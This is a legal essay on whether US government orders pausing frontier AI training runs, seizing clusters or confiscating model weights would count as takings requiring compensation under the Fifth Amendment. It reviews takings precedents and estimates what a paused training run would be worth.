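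Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), a case about union organizers on farms, extended automatic payment to forced entry. The Court said judges should ask whether the government has "physically taken property for itself or someone else" or has only restricted the owner's use of it (quoted on the legal news site JD Supra). According to Ross Runkel's *SCOTUS*, a summary of the ruling, the length of an intrusion affects only how much the government owes. By contrast, a claim over a ban on use can fail because the ban was short. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) thinks the persistence of the union visits strongly influenced the decision, so a single emergency visit to a data center might not count as a taking.

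The majority made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections that the government requires as a condition of a permit or license. The three dissenters had worried that the ruling would make ordinary inspections expensive. The majority answered that such access usually comes with a permit, license or registration, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Court Finds Fifth Amendment Taking in State Regulation Granting Access*. No federal law requires a license to train a model, so officials who entered a data center during an emergency could not rely on this exception. Congress could require a license and make inspections a condition of it.

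A license might not be enough, however, if the courts see it as a way around the Takings Clause. In Horne, the government argued that growers gave up some of their raisins in exchange for the benefit of selling the rest. Roberts replied that selling produce is not a benefit the government may withhold until an owner gives up constitutional rights, and he contrasted it with a permit to sell hazardous chemicals. Training a large model resembles both activities, because a company does it with its own machines on its own premises, but Congress might license it because the result could be dangerous. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI licensing could survive in court, Mark and Scher (2025) advise regulators to define what "entitlement" a company has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. Their aim is to prevent due process disputes, but the advice would also help the government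 against a takings claim. A developer that knew from the start that it needed permission would have less reason to expect compensation when officials withheld that permission.

### Taking control of a cluster, installing monitors or confiscating weights

If officials locked out a developer's engineers and ran their own work on its chips, that would be a physical taking under Pewee. The government would normally owe the reasonable value of using the property during that time. Calling the action a safety measure would make little difference, because under Cedar Point, a physical taking depends on what officials do to the property, whatever form their action takes.

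Monitoring equipment is a closer question. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in 1982 the Supreme Court found a taking in a law forcing landlords to accept cable television equipment on their buildings, although the equipment filled only about one and a half cubic feet and had hardly any economic impact. A monitoring box that officials permanently bolt to a server rack fits that ruling well, though the compensation might be tiny. Monitoring software is harder to classify because nobody enters the building and nothing occupies the rack. The software uses the developer's processors without consent, but the cable case and Cedar Point both depended on physical presence. If officials ask only for regular reports, there is no entry, and any claim would have to rest on trade secrets.

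Weights are a file, so officials could take them in different ways. If they removed every copy, the developer would lose the power to possess, use and sell the model, much as the Hornes would have lost their raisins. If they made one copy and left the original, the developer could go on using the model but would no longer be the only holder. If they ordered the developer to delete the file, the model would be gone, but the government would acquire nothing. Courts have long denied compensation to owners whose diseased cattle or trees were destroyed by officials to stop contagion, and the government would compare a dangerous model to those cattle and trees.

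Taking ownership of an AI company is the clearest case of a taking. Senator Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50 percent of the stock of the major AI producers through what he calls a one-time tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* argues that this would obviously be a taking, whatever he called it. The article considers it less clearly unconstitutional for the government to gain control of companies through regulatory pressure, as it says President Trump has done. Officials might use a pause order in a similar way, avoiding payment for a company's cluster by ordering it to stop training and then offering to lift the order in return for access to its computers.

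### Data centers, chips and the Lucas remark

A developer ordered only to stop its work would probably start its takings claim with its data center and chips, since it spent the most on them. It would still own them and could use them for anything the order did not forbid. The Penn Central test compares the lost use with the value of the property as a whole, so the developer would want the court to consider only the chips assigned to the stopped run. The government would ask the court to count the whole cluster or the whole company. The Supreme Court's guidance on this choice concerns land, so a judge would have little precedent to follow. The cluster seems a more natural unit than the run, because engineers can reassign chips from one job to another and the chips share a building and a power supply.

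The Lucas rule for a total loss would rarely help a developer, because a pause order usually leaves the chips some profitable use. Justice Scalia's opinion in Lucas also distinguished land from personal property, meaning movable things such as cars, goods and chips. He wrote that because states have traditionally controlled commercial dealings so closely, an owner of personal property should know that a new regulation might "render his property economically worthless," at least if the property's only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale.

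The remark is unhelpful to developers, but it has limits. Developers can point to Scalia's qualification because they use their chips for computing and do not make them for sale. When the government relied on the remark in Horne, Roberts confined it to regulation, reasoning that people may expect new rules about their goods but do not expect officials to carry the goods away. A data center's land and building are real estate, so the remark does not apply to them.

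Lower courts have relied on the same idea. South Carolina outlawed video poker machines in 1999 after allowing them for decades. In Holliday Amusement v. South Carolina, a federal appeals court rejected an owner's claim for compensation, reasoning that owners of personal property must anticipate regulation that could significantly affect their business. The court thought this was especially true of gambling, which governments have long regulated heavily. A developer could argue that AI training has no such history of heavy regulation.

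### Rented computing power

Developers that rent chips from others would have to base their claims on their rental contracts. In 1917 the Omnia Commercial Company held a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company for well below the market price. Before Allegheny had delivered any, the government requisitioned all the plate the mill would make in 1918 and told it not to honor the contract. Omnia said it had lost $990,000.

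The Supreme Court ruled against Omnia in *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923). Justice George Sutherland agreed that a contract is property and that the government must pay if it takes one. But he held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract, which was "not appropriated but ended." Sutherland wrote that if ending a contract counted as taking it, the government would owe money on an "appalling number" of contracts, since it had also taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

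The same reasoning would apply if officials requisitioned a cloud provider's chips for defense work and a developer lost capacity it had reserved. The provider could claim payment from the government, but the developer probably could not. If officials only ordered the developer to stop training, its claim based on the contract would be weaker than Omnia's, because the contract would survive and the developer would still have everything the provider had promised.

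A developer would have a stronger claim to compensation if the government took over its contract. In Brooks-Scanlon Corp. v. United States (1924), a federal wartime agency took over a customer's contract with a shipbuilder, which let it get the ship early and at the customer's much lower price. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the customer's contract rights and owed the customer their value. A federal laboratory that used a developer's reserved computing time at the developer's negotiated price would be in a similar position.

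Omnia also weakens compensation claims by a developer's customers. Legion, the company that sued over the Fable 5 order, described its access to the model as a contractual right. If Legion had sought compensation, the government could have answered that it ended Legion's access without taking the contract for itself.

### Weights and methods as trade secrets

Trade secret law is often the only protection developers have for their weights. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, while a mathematical process produces weights, and that patents cover only some kinds of AI invention. Information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because the public does not know it and its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

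The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. To register a pesticide, a company had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its research data, which the agency could use when it considered competitors' products. Whether that use was a taking depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted the data. When the law guaranteed confidentiality, Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy, and the agency could not use the data for competitors without compensation. A company that submitted data knowing the agency might use it had no such expectation.

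A pause order does not disclose a developer's trade secrets, so the developer would still have them when the order ended. Rivals might work out the same methods in the meantime, but the developer would then have lost its lead through competition, not disclosure. Monsanto would matter more if officials demanded training methods or weights in return for letting a run resume. If a statute promised to keep training methods confidential and officials later gave them to a competitor, the developer would have a strong claim. Neither Monsanto nor Horne resolves the harder case in which the government keeps a copy of the weights locked away. The developer would have lost exclusive possession, but the weights would remain secret and keep their commercial value.

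Courts also disagree about how to measure the loss of a secret. In Philip Morris v. Reilly, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. It did so even though tobacco was already heavily regulated. Musser notes that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publication destroys a trade secret completely, which made the law an automatic taking. The other would have limited the total-loss rule to land, but found a taking under the Penn Central test. If later courts follow the first judge, a developer whose weights the government published would not need to prove anything about its expectations.

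### Expected business

The largest loss from a pause may be the customers and revenue that a developer would have gained by releasing its model earlier, but this is also the hardest loss to describe as property. In Omnia, Sutherland quoted an older opinion that a new tariff, an embargo or a war may ruin individuals without giving them a claim, because the Takings Clause covers a "direct appropriation" and not indirect harm from lawful acts. This is no longer the whole law, since the Court has recognized since 1922 that a regulation alone can be a taking. But courts still treat lost opportunities this way when the government has not taken the business itself.

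Expected business can affect the Penn Central test because it helps show how much the stopped chips were worth to their owner. A developer would do better to claim that the order took the temporary use of its cluster, and to offer lost sales as evidence of that use's value. A claim for lost market share alone would be much weaker, since a developer never owned the customers it hoped to win.

### xAI's challenge to California

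xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has already used the Takings Clause to challenge a disclosure law. In December 2025 it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data behind their generative AI systems, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the company argued both that forced disclosure was automatically a taking and that it interfered with xAI's reasonable investment-backed expectations.

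On 4 March 2026 a federal court in California refused to block the law while the case continued. Musser reports that xAI had not shown that these general disclosures threatened any trade secret. The judge therefore ruled against xAI for lack of evidence and left the broader theory open. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and the appeal was still pending in June. Sokhansanj had noted in January that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would reveal anything valuable. Musser expects future laws to require more detail, in some cases including real trade secrets.

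Sokhansanj's point about timing applies more directly to pauses. AB 2013 covers models released since 1 January 2022, long before the legislature passed it, and he thinks this could strengthen xAI's claim. A developer could make a similar argument if it bought chips and began a run before any pause law existed, but not if it began after Congress had passed one. The Fable 5 order and the bills now in Congress complicate this because they make a pause easier to foresee, though none of them has made training pauses part of the law.

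### TikTok's challenge to the divestiture law

In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or see the app banned in the United States. TikTok sued, arguing in part that the law took its property without compensation. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that claim in December. It reasoned that the law did not remove all of TikTok's value, because ByteDance could still sell the business. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law against a free speech challenge and did not decide the takings question.

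The appeals court's reasoning would be less useful against a developer under a pause order, because the developer may have no buyer. If the order covers the run itself, a new owner could not continue it either. The government could also defend a pause by arguing that the developer could not reasonably have expected to finish the run, as it has in other national security cases. In Chang v. United States, petroleum engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company when the President imposed sanctions. The appeals court for federal takings claims held that they had no reasonable expectation of being able to continue, because it was common knowledge when they signed that relations with Libya were deteriorating.

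Government lawyers would say the same of a frontier AI developer in 2026, especially one that has itself warned about the dangers of the technology. This argument is persuasive for restrictions on exports or foreign users, which companies in many industries have faced before. It is weaker for an order to stop computing inside the United States, because investors cannot infer from general concern about a technology that the government will halt domestic work. If they could, the government could avoid paying any company in a controversial industry by pointing to the controversy.

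### Three pauses under the Penn Central test

The result in a real case would depend on the size of the loss. As a rough example, suppose a developer's chips earn income for three years, and the income falls steadily by a third each year as better chips arrive. If the chips sit idle during a pause of *T* years starting on the first day, the developer loses a fraction (1 − (2/3)<sup>*T*</sup>) / (1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup>) of their lifetime income. If it can earn 70 percent of the usual income by using them for other work, it loses only 30 percent as much.

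| Length of pause | Share of income lost if chips sit idle | Share lost if other work earns 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 percent | 1 percent |
| Nine months | 37 percent | 11 percent |
| Two years | 79 percent | 24 percent |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why other uses of the chips matter so much. The percentages would be smaller if a court also counted the rest of the company's property. As a separate defense, the government might argue in each case that the run was too dangerous for the developer to have any right to continue it.

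If the order stops one training run for 30 days, the government has much the stronger argument. Even if every chip sat idle, the developer would lose only about a twentieth of the chips' income, and it could move most of them to other work within days. Training runs stop for breakdowns anyway, so investors should expect some delay. The developer's best argument is that officials singled it out, perhaps overnight and without evidence, whereas the owners at Lake Tahoe shared their burden with a whole region. A court would count this in the developer's favor when weighing the character of the government's action, but is unlikely to find a taking when the loss is so small. The developer could strengthen its case by showing that the order also disrupted work that officials had no reason to stop.

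If the government stopped all training runs above a compute threshold for nine months, it would still have the stronger argument against a large developer with paying customers. The developer could use its chips to serve those customers and to train models below the threshold. Its American competitors would face the same rule, so it would not lose ground to them. In *Central Eureka*, the Supreme Court found no taking when an order closed gold mines for nearly 33 months, although that was a wartime order. Nine months is also less than the one year after which, Justice Stevens suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra*, courts might become more skeptical.

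A company that only trains models would have a much better claim. It might have no customers to serve and could be unable to rent out its chips for anything close to their value as a training cluster. If it owned the chips and had raised its money before anyone proposed the threshold, it could argue that the order had stopped its whole business for the quarter of the chips' useful life when they were worth most. This claim would have close to an even chance of success. A judge could reasonably find a taking for this company while rejecting a larger rival's claim under the same order. The first serious lawsuit would therefore come from a company of this kind.

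**An open-ended stop.** Suppose officials forbid one developer to train any model until they are satisfied that it can do so safely, and two years pass without a decision. The developer has the stronger argument here. In Tahoe-Sierra, Stevens rejected the owners' claim partly because land recovers its value when a ban ends, but these chips would have lost most of their value. The half-finished model would be obsolete, and competitors would have trained several generations of better ones. The developer also could not have planned around the pause, because it had no end date. The government could argue that the chips remained available for other work, which might reduce the loss to about a quarter. But that work would probably earn less each month as the developer's products aged and its rivals' improved.

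The developer would have to wait for this argument to become strong. In the first few weeks, an open-ended stop costs no more than a 30-day one, and a court could not reliably tell how long it would last. A company short of cash could fail before then. It might instead sue early and argue that the lack of an end date makes the stop permanent in practice. That argument would not bring the chips under the Lucas rule while they had other uses, but it would help show that the lost value was not coming back.

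If Congress imposed an open-ended stop on every developer above a threshold, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, a developer's claim would be weaker because no company would be singled out. A large developer that could still sell access to its existing models would probably lose for at least the first year. After that, its chances would depend on how much those models still earned and whether it had bought its chips before the law passed. A company that bought chips after the law passed would have known about the ban and probably paid less for them because of it.

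## Does an emergency, or an unlawful order, cancel the duty to pay?

A developer whose loss is large enough to meet the Penn Central test can still go unpaid. The government may argue that the training was too dangerous for anyone to have a right to continue it, or that an emergency left officials no choice. Courts often accept these defenses but disagree about their limits. If officials had no power to issue the order, a court can strike it down, but the government normally pays only for takings it authorized. The developer may then be able to resume training but receive no money.

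### Property that endangers others

Cedar rust is a fungus that barely harms red cedars but ruins the fruit and leaves of apple trees nearby. Apples were a major crop in Virginia, and state law required owners to cut down cedars that could infect an orchard. In Miller v. Schoene (1928), owners who had to cut down many ornamental cedars got $100 toward the cost of removal and nothing for the trees. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. Justice Harlan Stone reasoned that doing nothing would have sacrificed the apples, so Virginia had to choose between the two kinds of tree and could save the one worth more to the public. He saw no need to decide whether the cedars were legally a nuisance, meaning a use of property that unreasonably harms neighbors or the public.

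Nuisance law mattered more in Lucas, where Justice Scalia illustrated the nuisance exception with a nuclear power plant found to stand on an earthquake fault. The government could order the owner to remove the plant without compensation, because the owner never had a right to run a reactor there. But a legislature could not avoid payment just by declaring a use harmful, since it could describe almost any restriction as preventing harm. The California court that rejected the church's claim after First English had relied partly on a similar safety argument.

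A training run whose software was breaking into other companies' computers would easily fit the nuisance exception, because the law already forbids computer intrusion. Most pauses would probably come before any such harm, when officials feared what a model might do after training. No court appears to have held that training a powerful model is a nuisance in itself, so the government would need a broader rule to defend those pauses.

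The government could find a precedent for not paying in a case about nuclear fuel. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, because he feared that the spread of reprocessing would help other countries build bombs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ended the licensing proceedings for a nearly finished reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Its owner had built it under a federal construction permit when the government wanted private companies to enter the business. In Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States (1988), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that the government owed the owner nothing. It reasoned that nobody has a legally protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

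The Barnwell ruling is the closest precedent for a pause of AI training. The plant was expensive and had one main purpose, much like a cluster built to train large models. It had not hurt anyone, and Carter worried less about an accident there than about what others might do with plutonium. Officials who fear that criminals or foreign governments will misuse a model make a similar argument. The ruling also binds the Court of Federal Claims, where a developer would sue.

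A developer could still distinguish Allied-General, because nuclear operators had always needed a federal license and Barnwell never received one to reprocess fuel, whereas a developer needs no license to start a training run. Lucas, decided four years later, also fits poorly with the Federal Circuit's broad language, because Scalia warned in it about legislatures that label a use harmful to avoid paying compensation. But that warning concerned land that had lost all its value, so the Federal Circuit could keep applying Allied-General to smaller losses and to property other than land.

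### Acts of necessity

The necessity defense can apply even when the owner has done nothing dangerous. In December 1941, as Japanese troops approached Manila, the US Army destroyed the oil companies' terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. In United States v. Caltex (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government did not have to pay for the terminals. Chief Justice Fred Vinson treated the loss as a misfortune of war that the owners had to bear. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought the public should pay when the government destroys one person's property for everyone's benefit.

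The same idea covers houses that firefighters pull down to stop a fire. Merrill (2025), in *The Meaning of "Taken for Public Use"*, notes that a footnote in Lucas extended it to other "grave threats to the lives and property of others." If foreign spies were copying a model's weights and officials deleted the file to stop them, the government would rely on Caltex. It would have more trouble using Caltex to defend a nine-month pause, because officials would have had time to consider other measures and arrange payment.

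In private law, a real emergency does not always excuse payment. Merrill cites Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co. (1910), a Minnesota case in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged it. The shipowner was allowed to leave the ship there but had to pay for the damage. Merrill explains such payments as restitution rather than compensation for a taking. Douglas took a similar position in Caltex, but the Court has not adopted it for the government.

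Merrill criticizes the Supreme Court for collecting exceptions to the duty to pay without explaining what they have in common. His list includes taxes, criminal fines, forfeitures, spoiled food and the approvals that drug makers must obtain before selling a product. He proposes that the government pay only when it takes property to use as a "building block" in a public project. Under this test, a federal laboratory that took over a developer's cluster would have to pay, but officials who only stopped a run would not, however much the developer lost. The test is clearer than current law and would settle most pause claims in the government's favor, but ignoring the size of the loss is hard to reconcile with Penn Central.

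### The split over beach closures and police raids

Two appeals courts ruled on emergencies in November 2025 and gave very different reasons. In one case, Walton County, Florida, had closed every beach in the county, including privately owned ones, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The takings blog Inverse Condemnation recounts that the state had already limited gatherings on beaches to ten people standing six feet apart. The county's closure made it a crime for owners to walk onto their own beaches. A federal trial judge ruled for the county, relying on the pandemic and the government's power to protect public health.

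In *Alford v. Walton County* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 17 November. All three judges held that the county had physically taken the beaches and that there is no Covid exception to the Takings Clause. They distinguished limits on what people may do on their land, such as the state's rule on gatherings, from an order keeping them off it. In December, the county asked the full court to reconsider (Vasquez, 2025, *Another look sought in COVID-19 beach fight*).

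In the other case, an armed fugitive forced his way into Carlos Pena's Los Angeles print shop in 2022 and barricaded himself inside. Police fired dozens of tear gas canisters through the walls, roof, door and windows, and Pena put the damage at $60,000. The New Republic reports that the trial judge rejected his claim because the raid was a valid use of police power, the government's general authority to protect health, safety and order. The Ninth Circuit upheld the result on narrower grounds. According to Bond Case Briefs' *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the court ruled that the damage was necessary to protect the public, a hostile force outside the city's control had seized the shop, and the city had to act.

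Michael Berger, who represented the church in First English, argues in *There is no COVID exception to the takings clause* (2025) that the Supreme Court needs to resolve a split between the two rulings. The City of Los Angeles' *Brief in Opposition to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) denied any conflict over police damage, claiming that every appeals court to consider the question had refused payment for damage from reasonable police work. Both positions have some merit. A raid that lasts hours is very different from a county-wide closure, so a court could accept both results, but the disagreement is over whether an emergency can excuse payment once the owner has proved a physical taking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Covid Beach Closures, the Takings Clause, and the Police Power Exception* (2025) agrees that the county took the beaches but faults the Eleventh Circuit for not explaining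 why the police power did not protect the county.

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear appeals from Pena and from Amy Hadley, whose house in South Bend, Indiana, police had damaged in 2022 while looking for a suspect who had never been there. According to the Times Leader's *State police powers don't eclipse the Bill of Rights*, officers fired more than two dozen tear gas canisters, smashed windows and tore out walls. Hadley put her loss at $16,000, but the Seventh Circuit held that the Takings Clause does not apply to legitimate uses of police power. WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026) wrongly reported that the justices had "agreed" with that ruling. Declining to hear a case does not decide who was right. Hadley's claim under the Indiana constitution can continue in state court.

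Two justices did comment that day, in a case about parking tickets. Chicago can tow and sell the car of a driver with as few as two unpaid tickets, without crediting the owner for the sale. It sold Ryan O'Donnell's car for $273 in scrap after he failed to pay about $524, and the Seventh Circuit again found no taking because the city was using its police power. The Court did not take the case, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) that she had "serious concerns" about the ruling. She acknowledged that appeals courts disagree about whether the police power excuses payment, and wanted lower courts to consider the issue further. CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit* reports that she urged them to define any exemption narrowly and explain its source.

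None of these rulings would bind the Court of Federal Claims, which follows the Federal Circuit. In AmeriSource Corp. v. United States (2008), the Federal Circuit denied compensation to a drug wholesaler that had done nothing wrong. Prosecutors had seized its drugs as evidence against a pharmacy and held them until they expired, and the court ruled against the wholesaler because the government had seized the drugs under its police power. A developer whose model went out of date during a pause would have a similar complaint and would face the same obstacle. The split matters more for state orders, since owners can challenge those in the regional federal courts. A developer under a California order would have to deal with Pena.

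### Real, mistaken and invented dangers

Officials may be right about a danger, wrong about it, or lying. The table shows how the four rules would treat each situation, assuming the developer has proved that the order would otherwise be a taking.

| Rule | The danger was real | Officials were mistaken | Officials invented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance (Lucas) | No payment if existing law already forbade the use | Payment | Payment |
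| Necessity (Pena) | No payment while the emergency lasts | Unclear | Payment |
| Police power (Hadley) | No payment | No payment | Payment only if the owner proves the pretext |
| No emergency exception (Alford) | Payment | Payment | Payment |

If the danger is real, the length of the pause is likely to matter most. If a model in training starts attacking outside computers and officials stop the run within the hour, the government has a strong defense for the days it takes to find the cause. If officials keep the run stopped for a year after the developer has fixed the problem, the necessity defense no longer fits, and the government would need the police power rule or Allied-General. Alford's stricter rule would help the developer only if the order amounted to a physical taking. Locking engineers out of their data center looks much like closing a private beach, but an order to stop training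 does not, because the engineers can still enter the building and use the machines for other work.

The hardest case is a pause based on a mistake. Pena did not settle whether courts should judge necessity by what the police knew or by what was true, because the fugitive really was in the shop. According to the opinion, reproduced in Hall Approved's *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, the city defended only damage that was "objectively necessary" in an active emergency. A court might apply that standard to the facts as a reasonable officer saw them, in which case the developer would lose if officials had relied on credible but false evidence. This approach keeps officials from hesitating in an emergency, but it makes an innocent owner bear the loss when they are wrong.

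An older compromise comes from North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago (1908), in which the city stopped a warehouse's business until it handed over chicken that inspectors considered rotten. The Supreme Court let the city act before any hearing, partly because the owner could sue afterward and win damages if the chicken had been sound. The same approach would let officials stop a training run immediately and settle payment once everyone knew whether the danger had been real. But the owner's remedy in 1908 was a suit against the people who had destroyed the food, and modern federal officials have much more protection from such suits.

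An AI developer would also struggle to prove a mistake if officials disclosed no specific threat, as with Fable 5. In a national security case, the government can ask the court to keep secret evidence out of the trial. The nuisance rule is better for the developer, because under Lucas the government must identify the existing law that forbade the use.

None of the rules is meant to protect officials who invented the danger, but that is hard to prove. Sotomayor's statement suggests comparing a program's stated purpose with how it works. She thought Chicago's rules showed that the city was collecting debts, not protecting the public, partly because it could seize a car that had no tickets. A judge could similarly ask why officials had stopped one developer's run and not a rival's identical one, or why they had offered to lift the order in exchange for shares.

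A developer that proves the pause was a pretext could also defeat its own claim for payment. In Lingle v. Chevron (2005), the Supreme Court explained that compensation cannot make a government act lawful if the act is arbitrary or serves no public use. Such an act is invalid, and the remedy is to stop it. The developer would therefore need another way to recover what it lost before a court intervened.

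### Orders beyond an official's powers

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court of Federal Claims can award money for a taking but generally cannot cancel an order or block its enforcement. A takings claim under the Tucker Act requires the government to have authorized the act that took the property. If an official exceeds the powers Congress granted, the traditional view is that the United States has not taken the property because the official acted alone. Without this rule, any agency could commit the Treasury to pay for things Congress never approved.

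Under this rule, a developer that challenges an order could undermine its own claim for compensation. To get the order lifted, it would argue in an ordinary federal court that officials had no authority to issue it. If it won, the government could cite that ruling in the Court of Federal Claims to argue that it owed nothing. A federal statute also bars the Court of Federal Claims from accepting a case while the same owner has another suit pending elsewhere over the same facts. A developer that sues first to restart its run may therefore have to finish that case before it can ask for money, although it has six years to file its claim.

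The best-known example of an unlawful order is President Harry Truman's 1952 seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Congress had considered giving presidents that power in 1947 and decided not to. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court held that Truman had acted without authority, and the companies got their mills back. Returning the mills was a good remedy for a seizure that lasted about two months, but lifting a pause would help an AI developer much less if its model had gone out of date before the court ruled.

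Suing for negligence or another private wrong is unlikely to fill the gap. Merrill notes that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue over wrongs by federal employees, excludes acts that carry out a statute or regulation or that involve official discretion. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to keep training would almost certainly involve discretion.

### The CDC's eviction moratorium

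A case about rental housing has made the authorization rule less strict since 2024. In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many residential evictions nationwide to slow the spread of Covid-19. The ban lasted nearly a year, until the Supreme Court ended it because the agency had exceeded its powers under public health law. Landlords sued for compensation, but the Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case, reasoning that an order the CDC had no authority to issue could not be a taking.

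The Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one in Darby Development Co. v. United States, on 7 August 2024. According to the National Apartment Association's *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, the court agreed that the CDC had lacked authority for its eviction ban. It still considered the ban authorized for the purposes of the Takings Clause, because the agency had acted within its normal duties and had not violated an explicit prohibition or Congress's clearly expressed intent. The government can therefore be liable when an official misreads a statute in good faith, but may not be when the official defies it.

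The New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), which opposes broad agency power, had supported the landlords. Its *Amicus Brief* argued that a few rogue agents had not created the ban, because all three branches of government had taken steps that kept it going. NCLA also warned that refusing payment would encourage the government to take more property. That is a fair point, because a rule against payment rewards officials for exceeding their powers. But the Federal Circuit's approach is odd too, because the clearer the limits Congress sets, the more likely it is that an order breaking them will go unpaid.

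Rozenshtein doubts that export control law reached all of the Fable 5 order, but sending letters like it is part of the Commerce Department's ordinary work, so a court following Darby might still consider the order authorized. Suppose Congress instead allowed pauses of up to thirty days and explicitly forbade longer ones. If officials stopped a training run for six months, the developer might recover for the first thirty days but not for the remaining five months, when the order was plainly illegal. Congress could prevent this by also promising payment for any pause that exceeds the limit.

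In Darby, the Federal Circuit found that the landlords had plausibly stated a claim, as Marzulla Law explains, but they still had to prove it. Lawyers have sometimes overstated the ruling. Duane Morris (2025), for example, reports that the court agreed the moratorium was a physical taking, and that claims could run to billions of dollars. The landlords' theory also depended on the government forcing them to keep tenants they wanted to remove, which resembles the forced access in Cedar Point. A training pause doesn't force a developer to let anyone occupy its property, so Darby would help with the question of authority but not with the harder task of showing a taking.

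On 6 June 2025, the Federal Circuit refused the government's request to rehear Darby. The Solicitor General then asked the Supreme Court for an extension until 3 November to prepare an appeal (*Application for a Further Extension of Time*, 2025), but the government never filed one, according to the California Apartment Association. Darby therefore remains the law for claims against the United States, though the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

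### Refunds of the emergency tariffs

Some companies have recovered money they paid under an unlawful emergency order. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers law did not authorize President Trump's tariffs, and refunds followed. The importers wanted back the duties that the government had no right to collect, so they did not have to show that it had taken their property under the Penn Central test.

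Lawyers call money that the government collects without legal authority an illegal exaction. To recover it, the owner must prove that the government lacked authority, which can defeat a takings claim. The amount owed is usually simple to calculate because the government has a record of what it collected. A paused developer has lost time, income and perhaps its lead over competitors, but it has generally paid the government nothing that could be returned.

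A developer could still use the tariff cases to recover money it did pay, such as the daily penalties in the draft AI Kill Switch Act for defying an order. If a court later found the order unlawful, the company would have a strong case for recovering those penalties. A company that disobeyed and paid fines might therefore get all of its money back, while one that obeyed the same order would bear the full cost of stopping.

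### Customers and cloud suppliers

A pause also hurts companies that the order does not name. Their claims are usually weaker than the developer's, because the Takings Clause protects property, not the benefit of doing business with someone else. Legion, for example, lost access to a model it did not own. Similarly, importers could reclaim the tariffs, but shoppers who had paid higher prices because of them generally had no claim against the government.

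The Federal Circuit applied this principle to a heliport in Washington, DC, in Air Pegasus v. United States (2005). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal flight restrictions kept most helicopters away from the city, and the heliport lost its business. The court found no taking, because the restrictions applied to the aircraft and the heliport lost money because its customers could not fly. A cloud supplier that had reserved chips for a paused developer would be in much the same position. It would keep the chips and could rent them to someone else. If the developer stopped paying, the supplier would have to rely on its contract, which might excuse a customer whose work the government had stopped.

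The supplier would have a better argument if officials issued the order to it directly, because the order would then restrict the supplier's own machines. Officials might do this since a supplier can cut off a cluster even if the developer refuses to cooperate. The supplier's claim would still have to meet the Penn Central test, though, and a supplier with thousands of other customers would find it hard to show a severe loss.

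### How long a claim takes

Emergency claims move slowly even when the owner is winning. Darby's landlords sued in July 2021, according to the National Association of Realtors. They took more than three years to establish that they could bring a claim, and another year to defeat the government's request for a rehearing. They then returned to the Court of Federal Claims to litigate whether the CDC had taken their property and how much it owed. In Florida, the beach owners won their appeal more than five years after the closure, and Vasquez reported in December 2025 that no court had yet decided the amount. The gold-mine owners lost their case almost sixteen years after the wartime closure of their mines.

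A pause claim could take longer, because a judge would have to consider secret evidence and value a kind of property that no court has valued for this purpose. A training cluster's most valuable years would almost certainly be over by then. A large developer could wait, but a startup that had borrowed to buy its chips might need the money within months.

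## How much would a paused training run be worth?

If a court found that a pause order had taken a developer's property, it would normally award the rent the property could have earned during the pause, plus interest. At November 2026 prices, 30 days' rent on 100,000 chips would be about $210 million for an older model and about $780 million for a recent one. The award would be much smaller if the developer could use most of the chips for other work. It would not cover profits lost because rivals pulled ahead, which may be the developer's largest loss.

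### The rent a temporary occupier would pay

The basic rule comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1945). General Motors had a twenty-year lease on a Chicago warehouse where it stored car parts. In June 1942 the War Department took about 93,000 square feet of it for a year, and the company cleared the space in eleven days. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the normal rent for an empty building on a long lease. General Motors said it had spent more than $46,000 on moving, lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, and still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

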